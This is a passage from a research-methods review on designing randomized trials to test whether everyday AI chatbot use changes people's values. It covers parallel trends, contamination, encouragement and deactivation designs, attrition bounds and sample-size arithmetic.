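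| Difference between the companies | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the chatbot's effect is the rise at the first company minus the rise at the second, which had no chatbot: 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. A before-and-after comparison at the first company alone would give 0.20, because it includes the rise that also happened without a chatbot. Comparing the two companies only in January would give 0.25, because it includes the gap of 0.20 that already existed in September.

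This estimate relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the chatbot, average focus at the first company would also have risen by 0.15, from 0.10 to 0.25. Random assignment makes this assumption credible, but researchers who don't have it need another reason to believe the trends would have been parallel.

Difference-in-differences assumes that users' opinions would have changed as much as non-users' if they hadn't used chatbots, which can be badly wrong for opinions about AI regulation. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, to 74%. Among Republicans it fell by 9 points, to 61%. Suppose that 60% of the chatbot users in a study were Democrats and 40% were Republicans, with the reverse among non-users. If each party's opinions changed by these amounts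 in both groups, lack of confidence would rise by 8.4 points among users and 2.6 among non-users. Difference-in-differences would then show an effect of 5.8 points even if chatbots had none.

Researchers can check whether the groups changed in parallel over several waves before the exposure, although this doesn't guarantee that they would have stayed parallel without it. They can also repeat the analysis with placebo dates, on which nothing relevant happened. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this for the launch of ChatGPT, and the estimate for the real date fell within the range of the placebo estimates. Researchers should test before-and-after estimates of changes in values the same way.

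### Why a group without AI is hard to keep

When people assigned to go without AI use it anyway, the measured effect shrinks, a problem called contamination. Fang and colleagues' four-week ChatGPT trial had no such group, and forming one is harder now than a few years ago because more people use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, while in August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. The size of the increase is approximate because the wording of the question changed.

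Suppose chatbot use raises a value by 0.20 standard deviations, everyone in the chatbot arm uses one, and people in the other arm use them at the same rate as the general public. With the 2024 figure for public use, the gap in use between the arms is 67 percentage points, so the measured effect is 0.67 × 0.20 = 0.13 standard deviations. With the 2026 figure, the gap is 51 points and the measured effect is 0.10. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 1.7 times as many participants.

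Recruiting only people who don't yet use chatbots would reduce contamination, but few of them expect to start. In the 2026 survey, about a fifth of non-users, or about a tenth of all adults, said they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot in the next year. Non-users also tend to be older: 23% of people aged 65 and over used chatbots, compared with 66% of those under 30.

People can also encounter AI without opening a chatbot, since 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above search results. This affects experiments that use a search engine as the comparison. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) randomly assigned people in the UK to research political topics with a chatbot or an internet search, and measured their political beliefs, trust, and belief in misinformation. If researchers repeated this today without blocking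 the summaries, both groups might read AI-written text.

### Encouraging people to use AI

Researchers who can't control whether people use AI can still randomize something that influences it, such as a free subscription or a training session. In this encouragement design, some people in each arm will use AI and some won't. Researchers can estimate both the intention-to-treat effect and the complier effect, which is the effect of AI use on people whose use changed because of the assignment.

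Suppose that encouragement raises regular use from 50% to 75%, and that average personal focus ends up 0.05 standard deviations higher in the encouraged arm. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.05. Only a quarter of people changed their use, so if the encouragement worked only through them, the complier effect is

0.05 / (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.20.

| | Share of people | Regular use without encouragement | Regular use with encouragement | Effect of the encouragement |
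|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would use AI regularly anyway | 50% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Compliers | 25% | No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Would not use AI regularly either way | 25% | No | No | 0 |

The calculation requires several assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who receives the encouragement.
- The encouragement really changes use. If it raised regular use by only two points, researchers would have to divide by 0.02, which would multiply any error by 50.
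- It affects values only by turning people into regular users. Suppose a training session that presents AI as a way to get ahead raises everyone's personal focus by 0.02 on its own. Only 0.03 of the difference then comes from AI use, and the true complier effect is 0.12. The assumption also fails if the session makes people who were already regular users spend more time with AI.
- Nobody uses AI less because of the encouragement, as someone might who finds the reminders annoying.
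- One participant's assignment doesn't affect another participant's values.

Compliers are people whose regular use of AI depends on being encouraged. They exclude enthusiasts, who would have used AI regularly without encouragement, and people who refuse to use it. If AI changes enthusiasts' values the most, the complier effect won't reflect that. Researchers also can't tell which individuals are compliers. In the example, a third of the regular users in the encouraged arm are compliers, and the rest would have been regular users anyway. Comparing users with non-users within that arm would bring back the selection effects that randomization was meant to remove.

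Dividing by 0.25 also makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each arm and a value whose test-retest correlation is 0.72, the margin of error is about ±0.06 for the intention-to-treat effect and about ±0.24 for the complier effect, so a complier estimate of 0.20 would be consistent with no effect.

Field experiments on AI at work already use this approach. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) studied customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. Agents with access to an AI assistant could ignore its suggestions, so the researchers estimated the effects of access and of use separately. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) used random access to a chatbot to estimate how using it affected healthcare spending. A trial could apply the same method to values, using a questionnaire to measure them.

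### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also pay existing users to give up AI for a while. Several experiments have used this method with Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election and compared their results with earlier experiments.

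Most of the experiments measured affective polarization, an attitude to groups rather than a value priority. It is how much more warmly people feel towards their own side than towards the other.

| Experiment | Effect on news knowledge | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Lower | Lower |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | Lower | Higher, towards other ethnic groups |
| United States, 2020 | No significant change | No significant change |
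| France, 2022 | Lower | No significant change |

Arceneaux and colleagues pooled the experiments and found an average effect on polarization close to zero. The Bosnian experiment took place around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, and its researchers suggested that people who stayed on Facebook saw members of other ethnic groups express remorse, while those who left talked mainly with members of their own group. If so, the effect of leaving a platform depends on what people would have seen there and what they do instead, and the same is probably true of chatbots.

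Imperfect compliance makes the French result less conclusive. Only about 36% of people assigned to deactivate reported that they hadn't checked Facebook at all. The trial had a good chance of detecting an intention-to-treat effect (the average effect across everyone assigned to deactivate) of *d* = 0.14. If only that 36% were affected, the effect on them would have to be 0.39 to produce that average. This is a pessimistic reading, since many others cut back and some may have misunderstood the question.

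Other media experiments also suggest that effects on attitudes are likely to be small. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* cut the content 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 US election campaign, and found no detectable effect on eight attitude measures. According to *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), an experiment by Broockman and Kalla had people watch CNN instead of Fox News for almost six hours a week. After four weeks, their political attitudes had shifted by roughly 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. If a month of ordinary chatbot use had a similar effect on values, a trial with a few hundred people would probably miss it.

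Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active US ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and paid $40 for each week of abstinence. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Asking the control group to abstain for one day made the two groups seem more alike, which the researchers hoped would reduce demand effects.

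Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day arm (*p* = 0.03). People in that arm also reported more in-person interactions, but their emotional state didn't change detectably. Participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help instead. The trial did not measure values.

Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This figure comes from a single survey that only 442 people answered, while the figure for the trial itself is an average over the surveys during the two weeks, so the ratio between them, 1.6, doesn't measure how much of the effect lasted. People in the 14-day arm also said they were still using AI less, although the logs some of them shared showed no clear difference. The lower loneliness may therefore reflect continued lower use as well as a lasting effect of the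 original two weeks.

Of the people in the 14-day arm who completed the trial's final survey, 81% had fully complied. Dividing 0.10 by 0.81 gives an effect of about 0.12 among compliers, but this is probably an overestimate, because someone who sent one message in two weeks counted as non-compliant yet may have benefited from the rest of the break.

Zhao and colleagues argue that abstention experiments will become more necessary as non-users become scarcer. But these experiments have two important limits for research on values. They only cover people who will stop for the money on offer, which may exclude those who depend on AI most. Stopping also may not undo changes that AI use has already caused. If two years of chatbot use have made someone more ambitious, she will probably still be ambitious after two weeks without it. A trial that found no change in values during abstention would show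 that those values don't depend on daily use, but not that AI had never changed them.

### When access starts or stops

Sometimes a company or government changes people's access to AI on a date those people didn't choose, so events in their own lives, such as a promotion or a divorce, can't explain the timing. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of whether ChatGPT replaces conventional web searches, used one such change. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account, so households that already used ChatGPT anonymously all gained access to it that day.

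A staggered launch also provides a comparison group. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare petitions from these countries. Once Australians also had the tool, petitions in all four countries followed parallel trends again, which makes it less likely that some unrelated difference between the countries explains the results. Researchers could survey people's values during a similar launch. But the comparison ends when everyone has access, and eleven weeks is too short to detect a change that takes years.

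Bans work in the opposite direction. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizable but short-lived fall in users' output, and attributed the recovery to people finding ways around the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains how this biases estimates of a ban's effect. If a share *c* of users get around it, then

measured effect = effect on those who lose access × (1 − *c*).

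If losing access lowered personal focus by 0.10 and 40% of users found a way around the ban, the measured fall would be only 0.06. The political debate about a ban could also change people's views of freedom or security, even if they never use a chatbot. Outages avoid most of that controversy, but they usually last only hours. Researchers might be able to use them to test whether the values that come to mind at work depend on having a chatbot open, but not to detect a lasting change.

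These studies of launches and bans measured searches, petitions and output, not values. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a longitudinal field experiment on political attitudes, which are closer to values, but reports no results.

### A chatbot that changes during the trial

Companies often update their chatbots. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts in an online forum, includes a long timeline of changes to ChatGPT and its models. If an update arrives in the middle of a trial, the comparison with a group without AI is still valid, but the estimated effect averages over two versions of the product. The update also makes it harder to interpret how the effect changes over time. If personal focus rises faster after the third week, the cause may be the accumulated conversations or a new version released that week.

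Researchers can avoid model updates during a study by using one fixed model, as Kirk and colleagues did with an open model that they ran themselves. But in a study that lasts for years, participants would eventually be using a chatbot that hardly anyone else still uses. Researchers could instead have participants start in different months. An update would then reach some people in their first week and others in their tenth, so researchers could separate its effect from the effect of longer use.

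### Values that spread between people

Comparing users with non-users also gives an accurate estimate only if the users don't influence the non-users. A person whose priorities change may talk about them with her family, who may come to share them. Suppose that chatbots raise personal focus by 0.20 among users, and that contact with users raises it by 0.12 among everyone else. The difference between the two groups in a trial would be 0.08. But if half the population used chatbots, the average shift across the population would be 0.16, twice as large.

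Spillover can be larger than the direct effect. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment during the 2010 US congressional elections in which researchers sent messages encouraging 61 million Facebook users to vote. About 60,000 more people voted because they received a message, and another 280,000 because a friend received one. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the additional votes. The indirect effect came from close friends, who are the people most likely to influence someone's values.

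One remedy is to randomize whole groups, such as schools or workplaces, so that most people who influence each other are in the same arm. Arceneaux and colleagues similarly suggest asking groups of friends to leave social media together. Such trials need many more participants because pupils at the same school tend to change together, so 20 schools with 100 pupils each provide much less information than 2,000 unconnected people. Researchers can also give chatbots to half the pupils in some schools and to none in others. Comparing the pupils without chatbots in the two kinds of school would measure the spillover.

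A difference-in-differences comparison of schools with and without chatbots would miss AI influences that reach everyone. If AI changes what newspapers print or how politicians speak, the values of people in schools without chatbots may change too. The comparison would subtract that change as part of the background trend, even though AI caused it.

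## What does dropout do to the results?

Fewer than 40% of the people who enrolled in Fang and colleagues' four-week ChatGPT trial finished it. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but the final comparison covers only the people who stayed. Losing participants between measurements, called attrition, can create an apparent effect or hide a real one, even in a large trial.

Imagine a trial in which 100 people talk to a chatbot and 100 keep a diary. In each arm, half the people are ambitious and score +0.5 on personal focus, and the other half score −0.5. Neither activity changes anyone. In the chatbot arm, 20 of the less ambitious people leave because they are tired of hearing about careers. In the diary arm, 20 of the ambitious people leave because they decide they are too busy to write.

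| | Ambitious people who finish | Other people who finish | Average focus of finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 50 | 30 | +0.125 |
| Diary | 30 | 50 | −0.125 |

The chatbot seems to raise personal focus by 0.25 points. Both arms lost 20% of their members, so a check for differential attrition (loss that differs between arms) would show no problem if it compared only the dropout rates.

A questionnaire before the trial would expose this error, because it would show that nobody's score had changed. But it wouldn't help if people left because of how the chatbot affected them. If a chatbot made a fifth of its users lonelier by one point and all of them quit, the remaining users would look just like the control group, and the results would miss an average effect of 0.2 points.

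### Losses before and after assignment

Dropout before random assignment only limits whom the result describes. The people who remain may be unusually patient, but they are still assigned to arms at random, so the comparison between arms is fair. Dropout after assignment can bias that comparison.

Lyu and colleagues assigned people to a chatbot at the second of three waves, but their paper doesn't separate those who left before assignment from those who left after it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them, handles this better by counting dropouts from the last page that all three arms shared. From that page on, 6.3% of the control arm left, compared with 8.2% and 8.1% of the two arms that saw a disclosure.

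Excluding participants for a reason that arises after assignment has the same effect as dropout. For example, Lyu and colleagues had to remove one person who chose the best overall outcome in every dilemma at the last wave. Such a person is more likely to have talked to the outcome-focused chatbot, so removing them probably made that chatbot's effect look slightly smaller.

The exclusion rules in Fang and colleagues' trial are a bigger concern. The researchers excluded people who didn't keep to their assigned mode, but only people in the voice arms could easily break this rule, because their accounts still allowed typing while the text arms' accounts had no voice mode. They also excluded anyone who averaged fewer than ten messages per session, which may affect the arms differently too, because people who type and people who talk may exchange messages at different rates.

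### Lee's bounds

Researchers can calculate how far dropout might have distorted a result. One method, Lee bounds, gives a range for the effect on people who would finish the trial whichever arm they were assigned to.

Suppose 90% of the control arm and 80% of the chatbot arm finish a trial, and the observed effect is 0.15 standard deviations. Of every 100 people in the control arm, 90 finish, but only 80 would also have finished with the chatbot. The other 10, or 11.1% of the control finishers, have no counterparts among the chatbot finishers, and nobody knows which ones they are. The researchers therefore calculate the effect twice, once without the 11.1% of control finishers with the highest scores and once without the 11.1% with the lowest.

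If the scores follow a normal distribution, removing a share *p* from one end moves the mean by

φ(*z*) / (1 − *p*)

standard deviations, where *z* is the cut-off that leaves a share *p* beyond it and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For *p* = 0.111, *z* is 1.22 and φ(*z*) is 0.189, so the mean moves by 0.189 / 0.889 = 0.21. Without its highest scores, the control arm has a lower mean and the effect rises to 0.36. Without its lowest scores, the effect falls to −0.06. Attrition alone could therefore explain the whole observed effect, and this range doesn't yet include chance error.

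The method assumes monotonicity, which means that assignment can affect dropout in only one direction. In this example, everyone who finishes with the chatbot would also have finished in the control arm. That is plausible when one arm has more to do. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), one group talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while the control group only answered daily questions about loneliness. Most people willing to talk to the companion every day would probably also answer the questions. The researchers expected to lose half of the participants in these groups and planned to recruit 400 for each. Recruiting extra people keeps the margin of error small, but it doesn't reduce the bias from dropout.

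Monotonicity is less plausible when a trial compares two chatbots, since a warm one and a cold one may each drive away people who would have stayed with the other. It also fails in the diary example. Because the dropout rates are equal there, Lee's bounds would trim nobody and give the false effect of 0.25 as exact. Without monotonicity, completion rates of 90% and 80% guarantee only that at least 70% of people would finish whichever arm they were assigned to. In the worst case, researchers would have to trim both arms, and the range would widen to between −0.47 and 0.77.

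### Weighting and imputation

Two other methods use what researchers know about the people who left to estimate what the result would have been if everyone had stayed.

Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to finishers who resemble the people who left. If half of the lonely participants finish and 90% of the others do, each lonely finisher counts as 1/0.5 = 2 people and each other finisher as 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. This works if, among people with the same measured characteristics, those who left would have had the same outcomes on average as those who stayed. It fails if the lonely people who quit were the ones the chatbot upset. Every kind of participant must also have a reasonable chance of finishing. If only 2% of some group finish, each finisher in that group counts as 50 people, and a single careless answer can change the result.

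Kirk and colleagues repeated their main analyses with inverse-probability weights and found that their results held, although they don't explain in the main text what the weights correct for.

Multiple imputation fills in the missing scores instead. Researchers predict each one from the person's arm, earlier scores and other characteristics, and add random variation so that the predictions are as spread out as real answers. They repeat this to create *m* complete datasets, analyse each one and average the estimates. The uncertainty of that average is

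total variance = average variance within datasets + (1 + 1/*m*) × variance between the estimates.

The second term reflects uncertainty about the missing scores. Filling in each score only once would omit that uncertainty and make the result look too precise.

Standard imputation makes much the same assumption as weighting, and it also needs a good model for predicting scores. Researchers can't test the assumption with the data they have, but they can calculate how wrong it would have to be to erase an effect. If 20% of the chatbot arm is missing, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would disappear only if the missing people scored, on average, 0.75 standard deviations below their predictions, because 20% of 0.75 is 0.15. Costello and colleagues ran a similar test by assuming that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief.

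### Completion rates in the AI studies

| Study | Completed | By arm |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, month of conversations | 1,820 of 2,028 (90%) | No differential attrition, according to the researchers |
| Kirk and colleagues, single session | 86.5% of 1,506 returned a month later | |
| Teng and colleagues | 47 of 53 (89%) | Everyone had both kinds of conversation |
| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | 126 of 160 (79%), of whom 124 were analysed | 60 and 64 analysed |
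| Fang and colleagues | 981 of 2,539 (39%) | No counts in the main text |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 86% by the original account, 78–79% at the first recontact by a later one | 78% and 79% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 of 183 (85%) | 87% with the chatbot, 83% with word games |

Kirk and colleagues kept an impressive share of their participants for a trial that asked for a conversation every weekday. They paid an hourly wage plus bonuses for completing weeks, and allowed one missed session a week. Even so, a small difference in completion rates between the arms could matter. If 92.5% of the warm chatbot group and 90% of the cold chatbot group had finished, a test on two groups of about 800 would probably not have detected the difference. Lee's bounds would then extend 0.06 standard deviations either side of the estimate, about as far as the margins of error that Kirk and colleagues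 report for emotional and social health.

A five-point gap in completion rates between groups makes the results more uncertain when few people finish. Lee's bounds move the mean by 0.11 standard deviations when the completion rates are 95% and 90%, and by 0.23 when they are 41% and 36%, which is close to the overall rate in Fang and colleagues' trial. Comparing people with similar initial scores would narrow the range, by about half for loneliness, because people's ranking on it hardly changed over the month. But even 0.11 is larger than the trial's margin of error for comparing voice with text.

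Lyu and colleagues' result is less fragile because the effects were large. The simplest bad case is that they assigned 80 people to each chatbot and lost all the missing participants afterwards, leaving 75% of one arm and 80% of the other. The bounds would then move the mean by 0.13, and the effects two weeks later would still be at least 0.40 for deontological inclination and 0.60 for utilitarian inclination. But the bounds assume monotonicity, which is doubtful for two chatbots with opposite outlooks.

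Knowing when people left can also help explain why. In Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial, 89% of the dropouts left before the day 14 survey. The companion chatbot had little time to change them, so a slow effect of using it is unlikely to explain why most of them left.

### Six dropouts against 47

Teng and colleagues compared the six people who missed their two-week follow-up with the 47 who returned. They found no significant differences in initial ratings, age or gender, and took this as a sign that dropout was not systematic.

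The test was far too weak to support that conclusion. Initial ratings averaged 6.02 among the six and 6.06 among the 47, but the margin of error for the difference is about ±0.7 points, more than the 0.50 points by which the chatbot made ratings more lenient. The six were 2.3 years older on average, about half a standard deviation, and even that difference was not significant (*p* = 0.21). With groups of 6 and 47, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations.

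Comparing initial ratings also doesn't show whether the chatbot's influence faded more among those who left, which is what matters. All 53 people rated the events again right after the conversations, so comparing how far the chatbot moved the ratings of those who left and those who stayed would be more informative, although it still couldn't show whether its influence on the six who left faded afterwards.

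The six dropouts could have changed the result only a little, however. If all six had returned to their first ratings, the average fall after two weeks would shrink from 0.67 points to 0.59, so regression to the mean is a much bigger problem for this study. Attrition does complicate the claim that the effect grew, because a retention ratio should use the same people both times, and Teng and colleagues calculated their persuasion index from fewer people at follow-up than right after the conversations.

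A non-significant test for differences in dropout isn't reassuring even with a larger sample. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on persuasion and sycophancy in spoken conversations with AI, 186 of 870 people didn't finish, and 168 of them left before answering the main question. The researchers found no evidence that dropout differed across the four arms (*F* = 2.43, *p* = 0.064). But if the arms were about equal in size, that *F* implies a gap of roughly 7 to 12 percentage points between the arms with the highest and lowest dropout. With completion rates of 83% and 75%, for example, Lee's bounds would extend 0.19 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The researchers attribute most of the losses to technical difficulties, which is plausible for voice conversations, but these can also be more common in one arm than in another.

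### Dropout without random assignment

Dropout from a panel study can create a link between AI use and an outcome even if the two were unrelated among the people who started. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them (37%) completed the follow-up.

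Dropout could produce such a pattern in a hypothetical panel of 400 people. Heavy users return because the topic interests them, and happy people return because they have the energy. Unhappy light users have neither reason to return, so they are the most likely to drop out.

| | Started | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, happy | 100 | 50 |
| Heavy users, unhappy | 100 | 50 |
| Light users, happy | 100 | 50 |
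| Light users, unhappy | 100 | 10 |

At the start, half of the heavy users and half of the light users are happy. Among those who return, half of the heavy users are happy but 83% of the light users are, so heavy use looks harmful.

The researchers counted 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots as having zero use, and got consistent results when they excluded these people. That checks how they treated people who quit chatbots, but not the effect of losing 743 people from the study. Since the first survey covered both chatbot use and well-being, they could compare those 743 with the 439 who returned. The margin of error would be about ±0.12 standard deviations, so they could rule out all but small differences at the start, which the comparison between 6 people and 47 could not do. They couldn't detect people who left because their lives had changed since the first survey.

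## What trial would show whether AI use changes values?

A convincing trial would need weeks of exposure, a group that goes without AI, a validated measure of values, and a follow-up after the exposure ends. The table shows which of these the main experiments had. In the longest, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them it was doing so.

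| Experiment | Exposure | Group without AI | Validated measure of values | Last measurement after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One conversation | No | Yes | Minutes later |
| Lyu and colleagues | One session | Second experiment only | No | Two weeks, first experiment only |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | One conversation | No | No | Two months |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks of abstinence | Yes | No | Two weeks |
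| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Yes | No | Four weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Yes | No | None reported |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | No | No | None |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | No | No | None |
| Kalla | Eight weeks | No | No | None in the abstract |

None of them has all four features, and the only one that measured values lasted about half an hour. Web searches also turn up no registered trial with all four, though one may exist in a registry that search engines cover poorly.

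### Trials already planned

Some planned trials are close to what is needed. *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Cao, 2024) is a registered trial with 12,000 people in Latin America. It assigns them to 20 groups that receive different AI tools and news reports, and tracks their political attitudes for several weeks. The public registry entry doesn't specify whether any group goes without AI.

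*Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a planned trial of 10,000 people in France. Half would be asked to have daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days, and the other half would carry on as usual, including any AI use. The trial would measure loneliness and well-being, with the last survey at the end of the four weeks.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomized trial, lasting several months in 2026, of whether using language models changes how people see others and how willing they are to help or harm them. These outcomes are close to the value of benevolence, but the description mentions neither a values questionnaire nor a group that doesn't use AI.

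*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial of chatbot use with 600 to 900 people and a control group. The trial would measure political attitudes, with the last survey at the end of the six months, so it could not show whether a change lasts.

### What to estimate, and in whom

A trial could test whether three months of everyday AI use changes adults' value priorities, and whether the change lasts. The main estimate would be the intention-to-treat effect of an ordinary assistant on personal focus, compared with no AI. Choosing one outcome in advance limits false positives, and personal focus is the obvious candidate because Rahman and colleagues found that chatbots shifted it. But this outcome would miss a shift from security to benevolence, since both count as social focus. Researchers should also compare how much individual changes vary in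 each arm, in case assistants strengthen whatever each user already cares about.

Occasional AI users would be the most practical participants because they have had less exposure than heavy users and more of them would probably agree to stop. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a payment between $1 and $500. They estimate that half would accept about $11, but the average amount needed is $124.50 because some people want far more, and 12% refused even $500. Regular users wanted more than infrequent ones.

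Those offers were hypothetical, but Zhao and colleagues did pay participants $40 a week, which would come to $480 per person over 12 weeks. Researchers should pay participants in every arm the same amount, because extra income might itself affect people's priorities. They should also enrol only people who agree beforehand to accept any arm, so that refusals happen before random assignment and can't bias the comparison.

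### Four arms and one frozen model

The trial would have four arms:

- no AI, with software that blocks chatbots;
- an ordinary assistant;
- an assistant that gives extra weight to achievement and independence;
- an assistant that gives extra weight to caring for others and meeting obligations.

If assistants pass on the values they express, the values of people in the last two arms should diverge. If all three assistants shift people's values in the same direction relative to the no-AI arm, the cause is more likely to be something the assistants have in common, such as saving time or replacing conversations with colleagues. A trial with only the first two arms would need half as many people, but it couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

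The three assistants should differ only in the values they express. If the achievement-minded one were also more useful, people would use it more. A values trial therefore needs checks like those Kirk and colleagues ran before their main trial. They had 297 people rate their chatbot at different strengths of friendliness and ran the model through 12 standard tests of ability and safety. Most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the original model's.

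All three assistants should run on the same frozen version of a model, so that an update can't change the exposure halfway through. But participants may get frustrated with an ageing model and turn to a newer one. Logs and the blocking software would detect some of this use, but not use on a friend's phone.

### Twelve weeks, with enough relevant conversations

A long trial can still provide very little exposure. In Kalla's experiment with 3,160 participants, eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. One likely reason is that people rarely discussed the policy being studied with a chatbot.

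Conversations about values may be rare too. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT use in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. At that rate, someone who sends ten messages a day would send about 16 of these in 12 weeks. Values can also come up when someone asks for practical guidance, for example about a job offer. Requests for practical guidance made up 29% of use.

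Researchers could ask all participants to think through one real personal decision each week, either with the assistant or, in the no-AI arm, on paper. This would ensure that participants in the AI arms used the assistant for at least some personal decisions, and that all arms did the same amount of reflection. But it would make the trial less like ordinary use, so the trial would estimate the effect on people who regularly ask AI for personal advice.

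Twelve weeks would leave time for the novelty to wear off. A longer trial would cost about $160 more per person for each extra month, at Zhao and colleagues' rate, and more people would drop out.

### Measuring values and behaviour

Rahman and colleagues' parallel forms prevent people from repeating remembered answers, but shorter forms are less precise. In their preliminary study, a single 19-item form had an average reliability of 0.76, compared with 0.85 to 0.94 for the full 57 items. If people's true priorities at the start and end of the trial correlated at 0.9, observed scores would correlate at about 0.68 with single forms and 0.81 with the full questionnaire. A trial using single forms would then need over 50% more people than one using the full questionnaire.

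The full questionnaire is probably better for measurements 12 weeks apart, since few people will remember 57 ratings that long and any effect of repetition should be similar in every arm. Parallel forms would still be useful for extra measurements taken close together.

Researchers should also measure behaviour, preferably choices that require participants to give something up. *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games* (Jiang and Ye, 2026) is a registered experiment in which some participants can consult an AI before deciding, for example, how much money to give another player. A values trial could use the same games but have everyone play without AI, to test how people behave once they no longer have the assistant.

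A trial could also measure the advice participants write. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' advice shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's messages than with messages from someone else's conversation about the same dilemma, but they did not score which course of action the advice favoured. In a longer trial, raters who don't know which arm each participant was in could judge whether the participant's advice on a new dilemma favours personal goals or obligations.

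Behaviour is a poor main outcome, however, because it depends on many things besides values. If personal focus correlates at 0.2 with how much people give away, and that correlation is entirely causal, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in personal focus would change giving by 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that change would take about 39,000 people per arm if the analysis didn't adjust for earlier behaviour.

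### Hiding the purpose and fixing the analysis

Participants will know whether they have an assistant, but they needn't know how the assistants differ or that the study is about values. The values questionnaire can be part of a longer survey about daily life. At the end, researchers should ask participants what they thought the study was about and check whether those who guessed correctly show a larger effect.

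Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should register the main outcome, the comparisons, the exclusion rules and how they will handle dropout, for instance with Lee's bounds. A public plan could reveal the trial's purpose to participants, but registries let researchers keep some details private until the trial ends. Cao has done this, and so have Fréget and colleagues.

The plan should also define what would count as no meaningful effect. With 565 finishers per arm and a baseline measure that correlates at 0.8 with the outcome, the margin of error is about ±0.07 standard deviations. An estimate near zero would be good evidence against an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

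### Follow-ups at one and six months

If the assistants only made certain values salient, the effect should have faded after a month. Other studies have used the same delay, so researchers could compare how long different outcomes last. For example, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports chatbot effects on polarization that persisted after one month. A six-month follow-up would show whether a shift lasts that long in ordinary life.

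People in the no-AI arm will probably start using AI again once the trial ends. If that shifts their values in the same direction as the assistants did, the gap between the arms will shrink even if nobody in the assistant arms changes back, and the retention ratio will be too low. The comparison between the two value-laden assistants is less affected, because people in both arms can return to the same commercial products.

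### How many people?

For a simple comparison of two arms, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 2 × 7.84 / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For *d* = 0.1, which would move the average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile, *n* = 15.68 / 0.01 = 1,568.

Adjusting for a baseline score that correlates at *r* with the outcome multiplies the required sample size by 1 − *r*². For *r* = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36 and the required sample falls to 565. If 15% of participants drop out, researchers must recruit 565 / 0.85, or about 664.

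| Correlation with baseline | Finishers needed per arm | Recruits needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 565 | 664 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 941 |
| 0.6 | 1,004 | 1,181 |
| 0.5 | 1,176 | 1,384 |
| No baseline | 1,568 | 1,845 |

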